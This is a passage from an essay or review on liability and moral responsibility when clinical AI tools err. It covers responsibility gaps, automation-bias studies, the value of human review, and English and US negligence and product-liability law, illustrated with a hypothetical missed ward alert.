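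The choice of comparison may matter most. The example compares a false all-clear with no AI, but a claimant who alleges a defect might compare it with a correct output from the same product. If clinicians miss only 5% of cancers that the AI has correctly flagged, the relative risk is 8 and the probability of causation is 87.5%. NSO raises the harder question of what the comparison should be when clinicians with AI outperform clinicians alone. Suppose the AI correctly flags 90% of cancers and wrongly clears 10%. Clinicians would then miss 8.5% overall, less than half their unaided rate. The developer could truthfully say that its product prevents far more misses than it causes, but that is little help to a patient in the 10%, for whom the AI doubled the risk.

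### Many hands

The scan example has one clinician and one AI, but in the ward case the developer, the hospital and the nurse all contributed to the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which it is unclear how much each of several contributors should answer for. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, consider it particularly difficult when harm comes from the interaction of a model's design, its local setup, the workflow and how clinicians use it. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) says that doctors and healthcare organisations have distinct but interrelated legal duties, which makes it harder to apportion responsibility.

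Some invented figures show why interaction is a problem. Suppose the hospital raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40, and the man's score peaked at 0.38. A model trained on more surgical patients would have scored him at 0.45. Either the old threshold or the better model would have led to a page. Under the usual legal test, a party's act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, both the developer and the hospital caused the missed page. Each can also correctly say that the other could have prevented it.

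Now suppose his score peaked at 0.25, and the better model would have scored him at 0.35. The old threshold alone wouldn't have produced a page, because 0.25 is below 0.30. The better model alone wouldn't have either, because 0.35 is below 0.40. Together they would have, because 0.35 is above 0.30. The developer can say that its training data made no difference given the hospital's threshold, and the hospital can say the same about its threshold given the developer's model, even though the two together caused the missed page.

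Cohen expects the parties in such cases to blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted liability from one to another. Different parties also hold different parts of the evidence. The nurse's notes are probably the easiest to obtain, so an investigation that stops early will tend to find fault with the nurse.

### Would explainable AI solve the problem?

Explainable AI is a family of methods for showing why a model produced an output. Angus and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which describes the model's mathematics, from explainability, which infers how the model behaves from its outputs across many inputs. With deep learning, the mathematics may give little idea of how the model will perform in a clinic, and the inferences about its behaviour may not cover a situation that nobody tested.

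Explanations can also be wrong. Attention maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, but *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* cautions that they don't necessarily reveal its causal reasoning. The same review warns that a fluent explanation in a dialogue may be an incorrect account that the software composed afterwards. (Whether explanations help clinicians to catch errors at the time is a separate question, on which Strong and colleagues found mixed results.)

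Even a perfect explanation of the model's score would give an investigator only part of what they need. Suppose it showed that the model scored the man too low because his last lactate result was 20 hours old. His family could use that to identify a flaw and propose a safer design, but they still wouldn't know when the hospital raised the threshold, whether the pager was working, what the nurse saw, or whether antibiotics at midnight would have saved him. A record of events could answer the first two questions and much of the third. The last would need medical evidence about his illness.

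Records can provide some of the information that people expect from explanations. Noori and colleagues found BEACON's problem with old data by comparing logged scores with the age of the blood tests, without following each of the model's calculations. An investigator who has the stored input and the right version of the model can also change the age of the lactate result, run the model again and see whether the score crosses the threshold. An explanation method needs the same input and version, or it may explain a different output from the one the ward received. For most investigations, then, keeping records seems more urgent than making models explainable, although a claim against a developer may still depend on showing how and why the error occurred.

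Logs have gaps too. Noori and colleagues warn that a hospital that logs only high-risk uses of AI may miss failures that develop slowly in lower-risk ones. They also warn that its logs won't record a doctor's use of a consumer chatbot on a personal phone.

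## Is it fair to expect clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes?

Full logs from the ward might show that the deterioration alert sent no page, and that the nurse had the man's chart open ten minutes before midnight. Whether it is fair to say the nurse should have caught the program's mistake depends on how much control and knowledge the nurse had, since moral responsibility usually requires both. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, note that people are not excused if they lost control through recklessness or are ignorant through negligence.

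### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there can be nobody who meets these conditions. He starts with ordinary products, whose instructions describe how they will behave and so hand control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns the house down with a candle that is working normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

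A machine that changes its own rules in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover was acting on its experience on Mars. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept some harm for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

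This argument applies less well to the deterioration alert than to the rover. If the model did not change after it was sold, the developer could have tested it on surgical patients beforehand and found the weakness. The developer's ignorance may then be negligent, and so no excuse.

Matthias also gives a medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by allowing more false alarms. He thinks it would be unjust to hold them responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. That may be right, but these programmers knew false alarms would happen and chose them over missed cancers. If they are blameless, it is because they made a reasonable choice, and they can still explain why they made it.

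*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a harder case. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than he has classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have acted on his suspicion. He controlled the decision and knew a good deal about the system's accuracy, but he could not have known that this was one of its errors.

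### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Lang and colleagues describe two common arguments against the gap. The first is that if a well-tested system is right 97.5% of the time and using it has become the standard of care, then deferring to it was not wrong, even when the patient is harmed. The second traces the harm to a person, usually whoever chose to delegate the task. On this view, a hospital that lets software run a lottery for scarce treatment is as responsible for the result as if its staff had chosen patients by throwing darts at a board.

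Lang and colleagues reject both arguments. They think the appeal to standards assumes what it needs to prove, that meeting the clinical standard is enough to make an action morally permissible. They also think the radiologist differs from the hospital with the lottery, because he used the AI to help decide what to do, whereas the hospital had already decided and only handed over the labour.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related reply, comparing AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) agrees that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but objects that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it means for AI. In the ward case, nobody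 could say that everyone took reasonable care without first settling whether a hospital should retest an alert before raising its threshold.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that Matthias describes only one of four gaps:

- a culpability gap, when nobody is a fair target of blame;
- a moral accountability gap, when people can't explain their own decisions to those affected, such as a doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis;
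- a public accountability gap, when public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens, often because private contractors built the software;
- an active responsibility gap, when people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps, which large organisations produced long before AI through the problem of many hands. Distinguishing the gaps is useful because a remedy for one may leave the others open. Compensation from the hospital wouldn't explain the missed page to the dead man's family, and an explanation wouldn't make the next night's staff more alert to the program's weaknesses.

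### Answering without being to blame

The most helpful reply for medicine separates answering for a harm from being to blame for it. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened and show that he had taken care.

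Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, uses another of Kiener's examples to show why the obligation matters. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it is not answerable in this sense, because people have no general duty to guard against breaking vases behind doors. Drivers do have a duty to guard against hitting people, and clinicians have a duty of care to their patients.

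The answer can be short and need not include a technical account of the machine, so a doctor can give one even if nobody can explain the model's calculations. Under strict answerability, unlike strict liability in law, people who show that they took proper care can escape blame.

On this view, AI produces too many answerable people rather than too few. For a crash involving a self-driving vehicle, Kiener lists the engineers who wrote the control software, the team that tested it, the compliance officers, the interface designers and the users. He accepts that dealing with so many people is hard in practice. His condition also requires each of them to have caused the harm, which an investigator may be unable to establish after a medical AI error. It's unclear, for instance, whether the nurse caused the death by going to another patient first. A family shouldn't have to prove causation before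 anyone will talk to them, so the duty to explain probably has to begin when someone *may* have contributed to the harm.

Lang and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. They want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the companies that employ them to voluntarily share responsibility, even for things that are not strictly their fault, so that no one person bears all of it. The weakness of a voluntary arrangement is that a software company in another country can refuse its share much more easily than a nurse who sees the family every day.

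Someone can therefore be accountable for an error even when no one can fairly be blamed for it. Matthias's argument is a reason to be careful about whom to punish, but it doesn't justify silence from the developer or the hospital.

### How blame ends up with the clinician

In practice, the danger may be that blame falls on whoever was closest to the error, rather than on no one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technological system.

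One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management and design, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

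Elish objects to treating the operators' actions in isolation, when other people had designed the control room and managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks. She doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. The ward case is similar. The nurse relied on a pager that was silent because someone else had raised a threshold, just as the operators relied on a tank that gave no indication of the real problem.

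Elish's cases show how an operator can end up being blamed, but they can't show how often this happens in hospitals. Some doctors expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a psychiatrist predicted that if a colleague trusted a machine and a patient died by suicide, it would be "still the psychiatrist's fault". Another wondered how to defend a decision to disagree with the software. Conteh and colleagues mention a study of AI in diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists were responsible for the diagnosis, yet it remained unclear who should answer for 12 missed cases.

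In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply Elish's concern to the law, warning that clinicians may unfairly absorb legal liability for errors over which they have limited control. Experiments with mock jurors offer some evidence on how far that fear is justified.

Employers usually pay the damages, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that a lawsuit can still harm a clinician professionally and personally. It adds that if software companies can't be liable for wrong outputs, they have no financial reason to make their systems any better than they need to be to sell. Clinicians also face professional regulators who can remove them from practice, while software developers have no equivalent.

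### The checking dilemma

Habli and colleagues illustrate the clinician's difficulty with the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. When they wrote, researchers had tested it only on past records. A doctor would make the final decision on each dose, and Habli and colleagues accept that the doctor has the control and knowledge needed to be responsible for that decision.

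The doctor has much less control over how the model produces its recommendation. A patient may lose fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, and the model may recommend more fluid for someone a doctor can see already has too much. The model may also base its recommendation on a bizarre blood result that a doctor would attribute to a mishandled sample.

Their dilemma is that the doctor must either work out the right treatment independently, in which case the system adds little, or accept the advice blindly. Matthias noticed a version of this problem in a 2004 footnote. Having an expert verify every diagnosis would settle who was responsible, he wrote, but the lung cancer program was meant for places without one.

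The dilemma is less severe where checking an answer is easier than producing one. When CADe software marks a possible polyp, the endoscopist can look at the spot and decide within seconds. But to check that the software hasn't missed a polyp, the endoscopist has to search the whole bowel, which was the original job. Clinicians can therefore catch false alarms much more easily than misses. The deterioration alert is an extreme case, because to check for patients it missed, a nurse would have to assess every patient as if the program weren't there.

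### The case for holding the clinician responsible

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, issued guidance titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. It makes doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for resulting harm. Under the guidance, doctors should be able to give a clinical rationale for following an AI recommendation and be ready to defend a decision to depart from one.

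There are good reasons to expect clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes. The clinician is often the last person who can stop an error from reaching the patient, and may know things that the model doesn't. A rule that excused anyone who followed the software would also reward doctors for following it without thinking. Patients have a relationship with their doctor, not with the software's supplier, and Habli and colleagues point out that accountability supports patients' trust and guards against professional complacency.

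*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues on more philosophical grounds that clinicians can't transfer their accountability to a tool, because medical decisions require moral choice and software can't make moral choices. This is a persuasive reason not to hold the tool accountable, but it doesn't follow that the clinician must answer for everything, because the developer and the hospital are also made up of people who can make moral choices.

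The literature that Cano Abadía and Goisauf reviewed tends to favour a compromise in which clinicians keep the primary professional responsibility but vendors and regulators are accountable too. That seems right, provided it is clear what the clinician is responsible for. It is reasonable to ask a nurse why a grey-looking patient had to wait, but not to make the nurse answer for the shortage of surgical patients in the training data. The Federation's demand for a rationale works well for the first kind of question. Its broader claim about harm holds only if clinicians can usually tell when the software is wrong, and researchers have tested whether they can.

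### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, was a well-known early test of this bias in hospital clinicians. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

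The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a model deliberately biased, for example to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of highlighted areas on the X-ray.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
| --- | --- |
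| Standard AI | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good. Adding explanations recovered only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have made no difference. They should have helped clinicians to spot the bias, because they could highlight areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

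These models classified images and patient data, but clinicians now also consult language models, which generate fluent arguments for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

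Doctors who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). That is an average over all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with correct advice, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

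The trial was small. It also had no group working without AI, so unlike Jabbour and colleagues' study, it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than having no advice. But the doctors had more training than many hospitals are likely to offer and didn't have to use the model, and they still missed errors in its advice.

Both experiments used written cases. At a bedside, clinicians can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, which should help them catch errors. But they also get interrupted and have other patients waiting, so they may miss more. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

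AI may still help clinicians overall. Strong and colleagues found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive results. But overall results can hide what happens in the minority of cases where the software errs, and those are the cases that matter for blame. Any lawsuit would be about the five scans a radiologist read worse with AI, even if the radiologist read 95 others better.

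Their review also supports caution about explanations. Of 53 studies on explanations or on how systems communicate uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, and that some kinds of explanation added to mental workload or led users to see more certainty than the AI's output justified. Trust was measured in 57 of the 140 studies, but 41 of these relied mainly on participants' self-reports, and a clinician who reports being sceptical of AI may still follow it when it's wrong.

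### What makes a review real

It is fair to hold clinicians responsible for catching an AI's mistakes only if they have a real chance to catch them. They need time, information that didn't come from the AI, knowledge of how often and where the AI fails, and the power to override it.

**Time.** The nurse had eight patients. If a proper assessment takes six minutes, assessing all of them every hour would take 48 minutes, leaving 12 for everything else. The hospital presumably used the alert because it couldn't expect nurses to do that. Habli and colleagues include workload among the pressures that affect whether a clinician follows a recommendation. A hospital that cuts staff because it has bought an AI, and then relies on the remaining staff to check the AI, has cut the time available for that checking.

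Clinicians are better placed to catch an AI's mistakes when they have information from another source, because looking again at the same screen adds little if the screen is wrong or incomplete. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of readings but no direct one of the water level. The nurse did have independent information, because the man looked grey. Clinicians can protect such impressions by forming a view before they see the AI's output, though this takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. They also need to keep the skill to form that view, and evidence from colonoscopy suggests that doctors' unaided performance may decline after they get used to AI.

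**Known error rates.** Lang and colleagues describe an "anticipatory gap" in responsibility for predicting when, where and for whom a system's errors will occur. An invented example shows why this matters at the bedside. Suppose 30% of patients who look as grey as this man are deteriorating, and the alert pages for 80% of deteriorating patients and wrongly for 10% of the others. Among 100 such patients, the alert stays silent for 6 of the 30 who are deteriorating and 63 of the 70 who are not. If the alert has stayed silent overnight, the chance that a grey-looking patient is deteriorating is therefore 6 in 69, or about 9%.

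Now suppose the alert catches only 40% of deteriorating *surgical* patients. It stays silent for 18 of the 30, so the chance that a patient is deteriorating despite the silence is 18 in 81, or 22%. The nurse sees the same grey face and silent pager in both situations, but the risk is two and a half times as high in the second. Only the developer or the hospital could have told the nurse how often the alert catches deteriorating surgical patients. If they never measured this or never passed it on, they are partly responsible for the nurse's mistake in relying on the pager.

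**Power to override.** Clinicians need permission to override the software and a quick way to do so. Formal permission may not be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know their legal duties but misuse an AI weapon because they lack training or can't resist pressure from superiors. A junior doctor who has to justify every override to a manager, but never an acceptance, faces a milder form of the same pressure. Overriding is also dangerous without good information. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked that information when they used their authority to override the automatic pumps and shut off cooling water the reactor needed.

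### How much weight can a human check bear?

Hospitals often treat a human check as the safeguard that makes an imperfect AI acceptable, and European law requires human oversight for some systems. Yet a reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them. Suppose the reviewer changes 2% of the AI's correct outputs to wrong ones, and correctly fixes 60% of its errors. (These figures are also invented.)

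| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors left after review | Share of AI errors the reviewer must fix to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 58 | 18% |
| 50 | 39 | 38% |
| 20 | 28 | 98% |
| 10 | 24 | Impossible |

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and w is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. With an AI that makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases, this reviewer removes almost half of them. With one that makes 10, the same reviewer more than doubles the total.

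The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a hospital might accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed cancer. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to intervene in every case. A reviewer who overrides the AI only on strong independent evidence, such as visible signs of fluid overload, will change far fewer correct outputs to wrong ones. If w falls to 0.2%, review of the most accurate AI in the table breaks even when the reviewer fixes 20% of its errors.

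A human check is worth having when the AI errs fairly often, or when the clinician can see something the AI can't. It is weak protection against rare errors that look like correct outputs, and weaker still when the AI fails to flag a problem. A developer's accuracy figures don't show how well the check works, because they measure only the model. As Habli and colleagues put it, the system that needs assurance now includes the clinician. Until someone has tested the clinician and the AI together on cases where the AI is wrong, a hospital has no good reason to assume its staff will catch most of the errors.

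On the ward, then, the nurse should explain the decision made at midnight, and might deserve some criticism if there was time to look at a patient who seemed ill. But the hospital and the developer should have to explain their parts too. The hospital decided how many patients each nurse would have and how high a score had to be before the pager went off, and the developer knew, or should have known, which patients its model tended to miss.

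## Whom does the law hold liable today, and how do jurors judge?

The dead man's family could sue the nurse, the hospital or the developer. In the United States and England, the family would usually have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. Strict product liability is an exception, but courts have been slow to apply it to software. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, said in its September 2026 guidance that patients are far more likely to sue the NHS body that treated them than the AI's developer.

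### Claims against the clinician

To win a negligence claim against the nurse, the family must prove that the nurse owed the man a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused his injury. Nobody would dispute the duty. Causation would be hard to prove for the reasons already given, and most of the remaining argument would be about the standard of care.

English judges apply a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that this opinion must have a logical basis. American states word their tests differently, but the tests typically compare the doctor's conduct with what a competent clinician in the same field would have done.

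If responsible nurses elsewhere would also have let a grey-looking patient wait while the alert was silent, the nurse has a defence, unless the court finds that practice illogical. But the alert may be too new for any settled practice to exist. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an expert group's legal statement, concludes that *Bolam* still applies. NHS Resolution agrees, but adds that no case law has yet clarified the standard for care that involves AI. It expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, followed the training and guidance, or disregarded known limitations. If nobody told the nurse about the shortage of surgical patients in the training data, the nurse can hardly have disregarded that limitation.

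Clinicians may also acquire new duties because of AI that their patients use. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that American doctors may need to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their medicines. They cite a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination that can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors already have to ask what patients are taking, but a patient might not mention a drug they stopped on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon present the new duty as a prediction and cite no ruling that imposes it.

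### Claims against the hospital

A hospital can be liable for someone else's negligence or for its own. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, and would usually cover the nurse. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so a patient may instead have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own.

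The law firm Clyde & Co expects NHS trusts in England that use AI to have a non-delegable duty of care. A trust with such a duty can't escape liability by showing that it left the work to a competent contractor. The patient still has to prove that someone failed to take care, but not whether it was the trust or its supplier. Smaller providers such as general practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI transcription software, according to NHS England guidance reported in Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners.

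The family's best claim may be that the hospital was negligent when it raised the threshold. The family wouldn't need to prove that the nurse did anything wrong, only that a reasonable hospital would have checked how many deteriorating patients the new setting would miss. American law on a hospital's duty to check the products it uses is less settled. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to make a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated them. The judges worried about requiring hospitals to repeat the FDA's work with less data. That worry seems weaker for AI, because a hospital can use its own records to check how a model performs on its patients, something the FDA never tested.

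### Claims against the developer

The family could claim that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect: flawed design, faulty manufacture, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Manufacturing defects are rarely relevant to software because every copy is normally the same. The shortage of surgical patients could be a design defect, and failing to tell hospitals about it could be a warning defect.

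**Is software a product?** Mello and Guha found that American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object. Courts have also tended to see clinical software as advice to a doctor, which makes it look more like a service. If the alert isn't a product, the family has to prove that the developer was careless. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could bear all the liability for a defective system because the law doesn't clearly define AI as a product (New Law Journal, *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*). The Society has an interest in moving costs to developers, but NHS Resolution's expectation about who will be sued suggests the worry is reasonable. The European Union's new product liability law, by contrast, expressly covers software.

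American courts may be changing their approach. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal district court held that a chatbot could count as a product in a design-defect claim, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The case settled in January 2026, before a higher court could review the ruling. It also concerned a consumer chatbot, and a developer of hospital software could argue that its product is different because a clinician decides what to do.

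Under the **learned-intermediary rule**, manufacturers of drugs and devices can normally meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the clinician, who is then responsible for telling the patient. Etkin and Joralemon think this rule may protect developers whose AI advises a clinician, although other scholars doubt that a doctor can act as a real intermediary for a system whose reasoning is hidden. The protection doesn't apply when a chatbot advises a patient directly. Because the rule requires an adequate warning, the deterioration alert's developer couldn't rely on it if neither the hospital nor the nurse had been told about the surgical patients.

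Federal approval of a device can block, or pre-empt, claims under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state claims that a device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that came through the 510(k) route, because that route focuses on equivalence to an existing device, not safety. Since very few AI devices have premarket approval, few developers are likely to have this defence. Neither ruling dealt with De Novo, the FDA's route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device.

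### Who is exposed when the doctor and the AI disagree?

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen set out eight situations to show how ordinary American malpractice law would treat a doctor who uses AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) based an experiment on the 2019 example of a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The standard chemotherapy dose is 900 mg every three weeks, but an AI system may recommend 4,500 mg instead.

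The grid concerns only the doctor. The last column below adds other parties that an injured patient might try to sue.

| AI recommends | AI is | Doctor | Result | Doctor's likely position | Others exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Right | Accepts | No injury | No claim | None |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Injury | Liable | Hospital |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Accepts | Injury | Not liable | Developer, though the advice matched normal practice |
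| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | No injury | No claim | None |
| High dose | Right | Accepts | No injury | No claim | None |
| High dose | Right | Rejects | Injury | Not liable | Probably none |
| High dose | Wrong | Accepts | Injury | Liable | Hospital and developer |
| High dose | Wrong | Rejects | No injury | No claim | None |

The AI's advice does not change the doctor's liability in any of these situations. The doctor is liable only if they give the high dose and it injures the patient. The legally safest way for doctors to use the AI is therefore to follow its advice only when it matches normal practice, which is bad for a patient who needs the unusual dose.

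Two of the results could change. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation for the high dose may have a defence if following the AI becomes an accepted practice. If it becomes the only accepted practice, a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation for it may be liable. That is likely to take longer, because American courts often protect doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority.

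The grid suits treatment decisions better than scan readings. A dose can be standard or nonstandard, but there is no standard answer to whether a particular scan shows a bleed. Jurors must instead decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and a correct flag from the AI may influence their answer. The ward case is also hard to place in the grid, because it depends on the usual practice. The nurse who relied on the silent pager is in the position of the doctor who accepted the wrong high dose if nurses usually check a grey-looking patient promptly, but in that of the doctor who gave the standard dose if such a patient normally waits his turn.

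### What the cases show so far

Mello and Guha drew their 51 decisions from 803 American cases. The claims mainly involved software that managed care or resources, software that doctors consulted when making decisions, and software inside medical devices. Much of this software was not AI, so the decisions mostly show how courts may reason about AI by analogy. They also leave out the many disputes that parties settled privately, which could include the strongest claims.

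The newer cases are still at an early stage. The companies deny the allegations behind the stroke patients' claims over the TruDi sinus-surgery system. A wrongful-death claim against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns a chatbot that people use without a clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a commentator named Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution in England has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. These claims may take years to reach a judgment, and any that settle won't produce one.

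### How contracts and insurance move the cost

A hospital's contract with a developer usually can't reduce what a patient is entitled to, but it can determine who ends up paying. Suppose the family wins £600,000 from the hospital, mainly because of the flaw in the model. If the contract requires the developer to indemnify the hospital in full, the developer repays the whole sum. If it caps the developer's liability at £100,000, the hospital bears the other £500,000. Without an indemnity, the hospital may have to bring its own claim against the developer and face many of the same problems of proof that the family did.

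The conditions matter as much as the amount. A contract might cancel the indemnity if the customer changes the product's settings, so this hospital could lose all its protection by raising the threshold. Mello and Guha recommend that healthcare organisations negotiate these agreements carefully. NHS Resolution tells NHS bodies to require suppliers to hold adequate indemnity cover and to establish a clear route for recovering money after a claim. It also warns that product liability law may not cover harm that appears only after a long delay, as can happen when software misses an early cancer.

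Hospitals can afford a larger share of liability if AI prevents enough injuries. Suppose a hospital pays for one third of 120 injuries a year, or 40. Under a new contract that makes it pay for two thirds, it pays less only if the AI cuts the total below 60. A hospital that doesn't expect such a large improvement has a financial reason to refuse the contract, even if the AI would make patients safer.

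Insurance exclusions shift costs in a similar way. If a malpractice policy excluded harm from software that no regulator had reviewed, the insured hospital or doctor would pay those claims themselves. A self-employed doctor might be unable to, and then the patient might get nothing. NHS Resolution's state scheme is broader, covering negligence claims even when staff use AI in unapproved ways, as long as they are treating NHS patients as part of their jobs. It won't pay to defend staff who wilfully departed from approved processes against criminal charges of gross negligence.

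### Is it negligent to ignore an AI that is better than most doctors?

Berz argues that under English law, a doctor isn't negligent merely for ignoring a system with better average results. She is writing about software that analyses data to support diagnosis, not generative AI. Her main reason is that the law requires doctors to act reasonably given what they can know, and doctors can tell little from an average about how reliable a system is for the patient in front of them. She adds that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor.

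On her account, doctors have no duty to use an AI system unless a regulator has approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its data, purpose and limits. If all three conditions hold, a doctor who doesn't use the system has to explain why. It would be enough that the patient refused or was unlike the patients the system was built for, but a general feeling of unease wouldn't suffice.

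A doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. Berz also thinks that relying on an endorsed system is ordinarily reasonable, but that a doctor can be negligent for using it outside its intended purpose or ignoring symptoms that contradict its output.

Averages can mislead. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with cancer, 100 belong to a group that was rare in the AI's training data.

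| Who decides | Missed among the 900 others | Missed among the 100 in the rare group | Total missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors alone | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| AI alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| AI for the 900, doctors for the 100 | 45 | 10 | 55 |

A rule that doctors must always defer to the AI would prevent 25 missed cancers overall, but would triple them in the rare group. If doctors know the error rates for each group, they can do better than either rule. This supports Berz's demand for information before a hospital starts using a system. She also suggests that doctors may have to tell patients when a system is known to be less reliable for their group.

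Her comparison with the individual doctor is less convincing. As she explains, English law holds doctors to an objective standard, so it makes no allowance for a doctor with below-average skill. Whether the AI would have done better than the particular doctor may matter for causation, since an excellent radiologist might have missed fewer cancers without it. But that doesn't seem a good reason to lower the standard for everyone.

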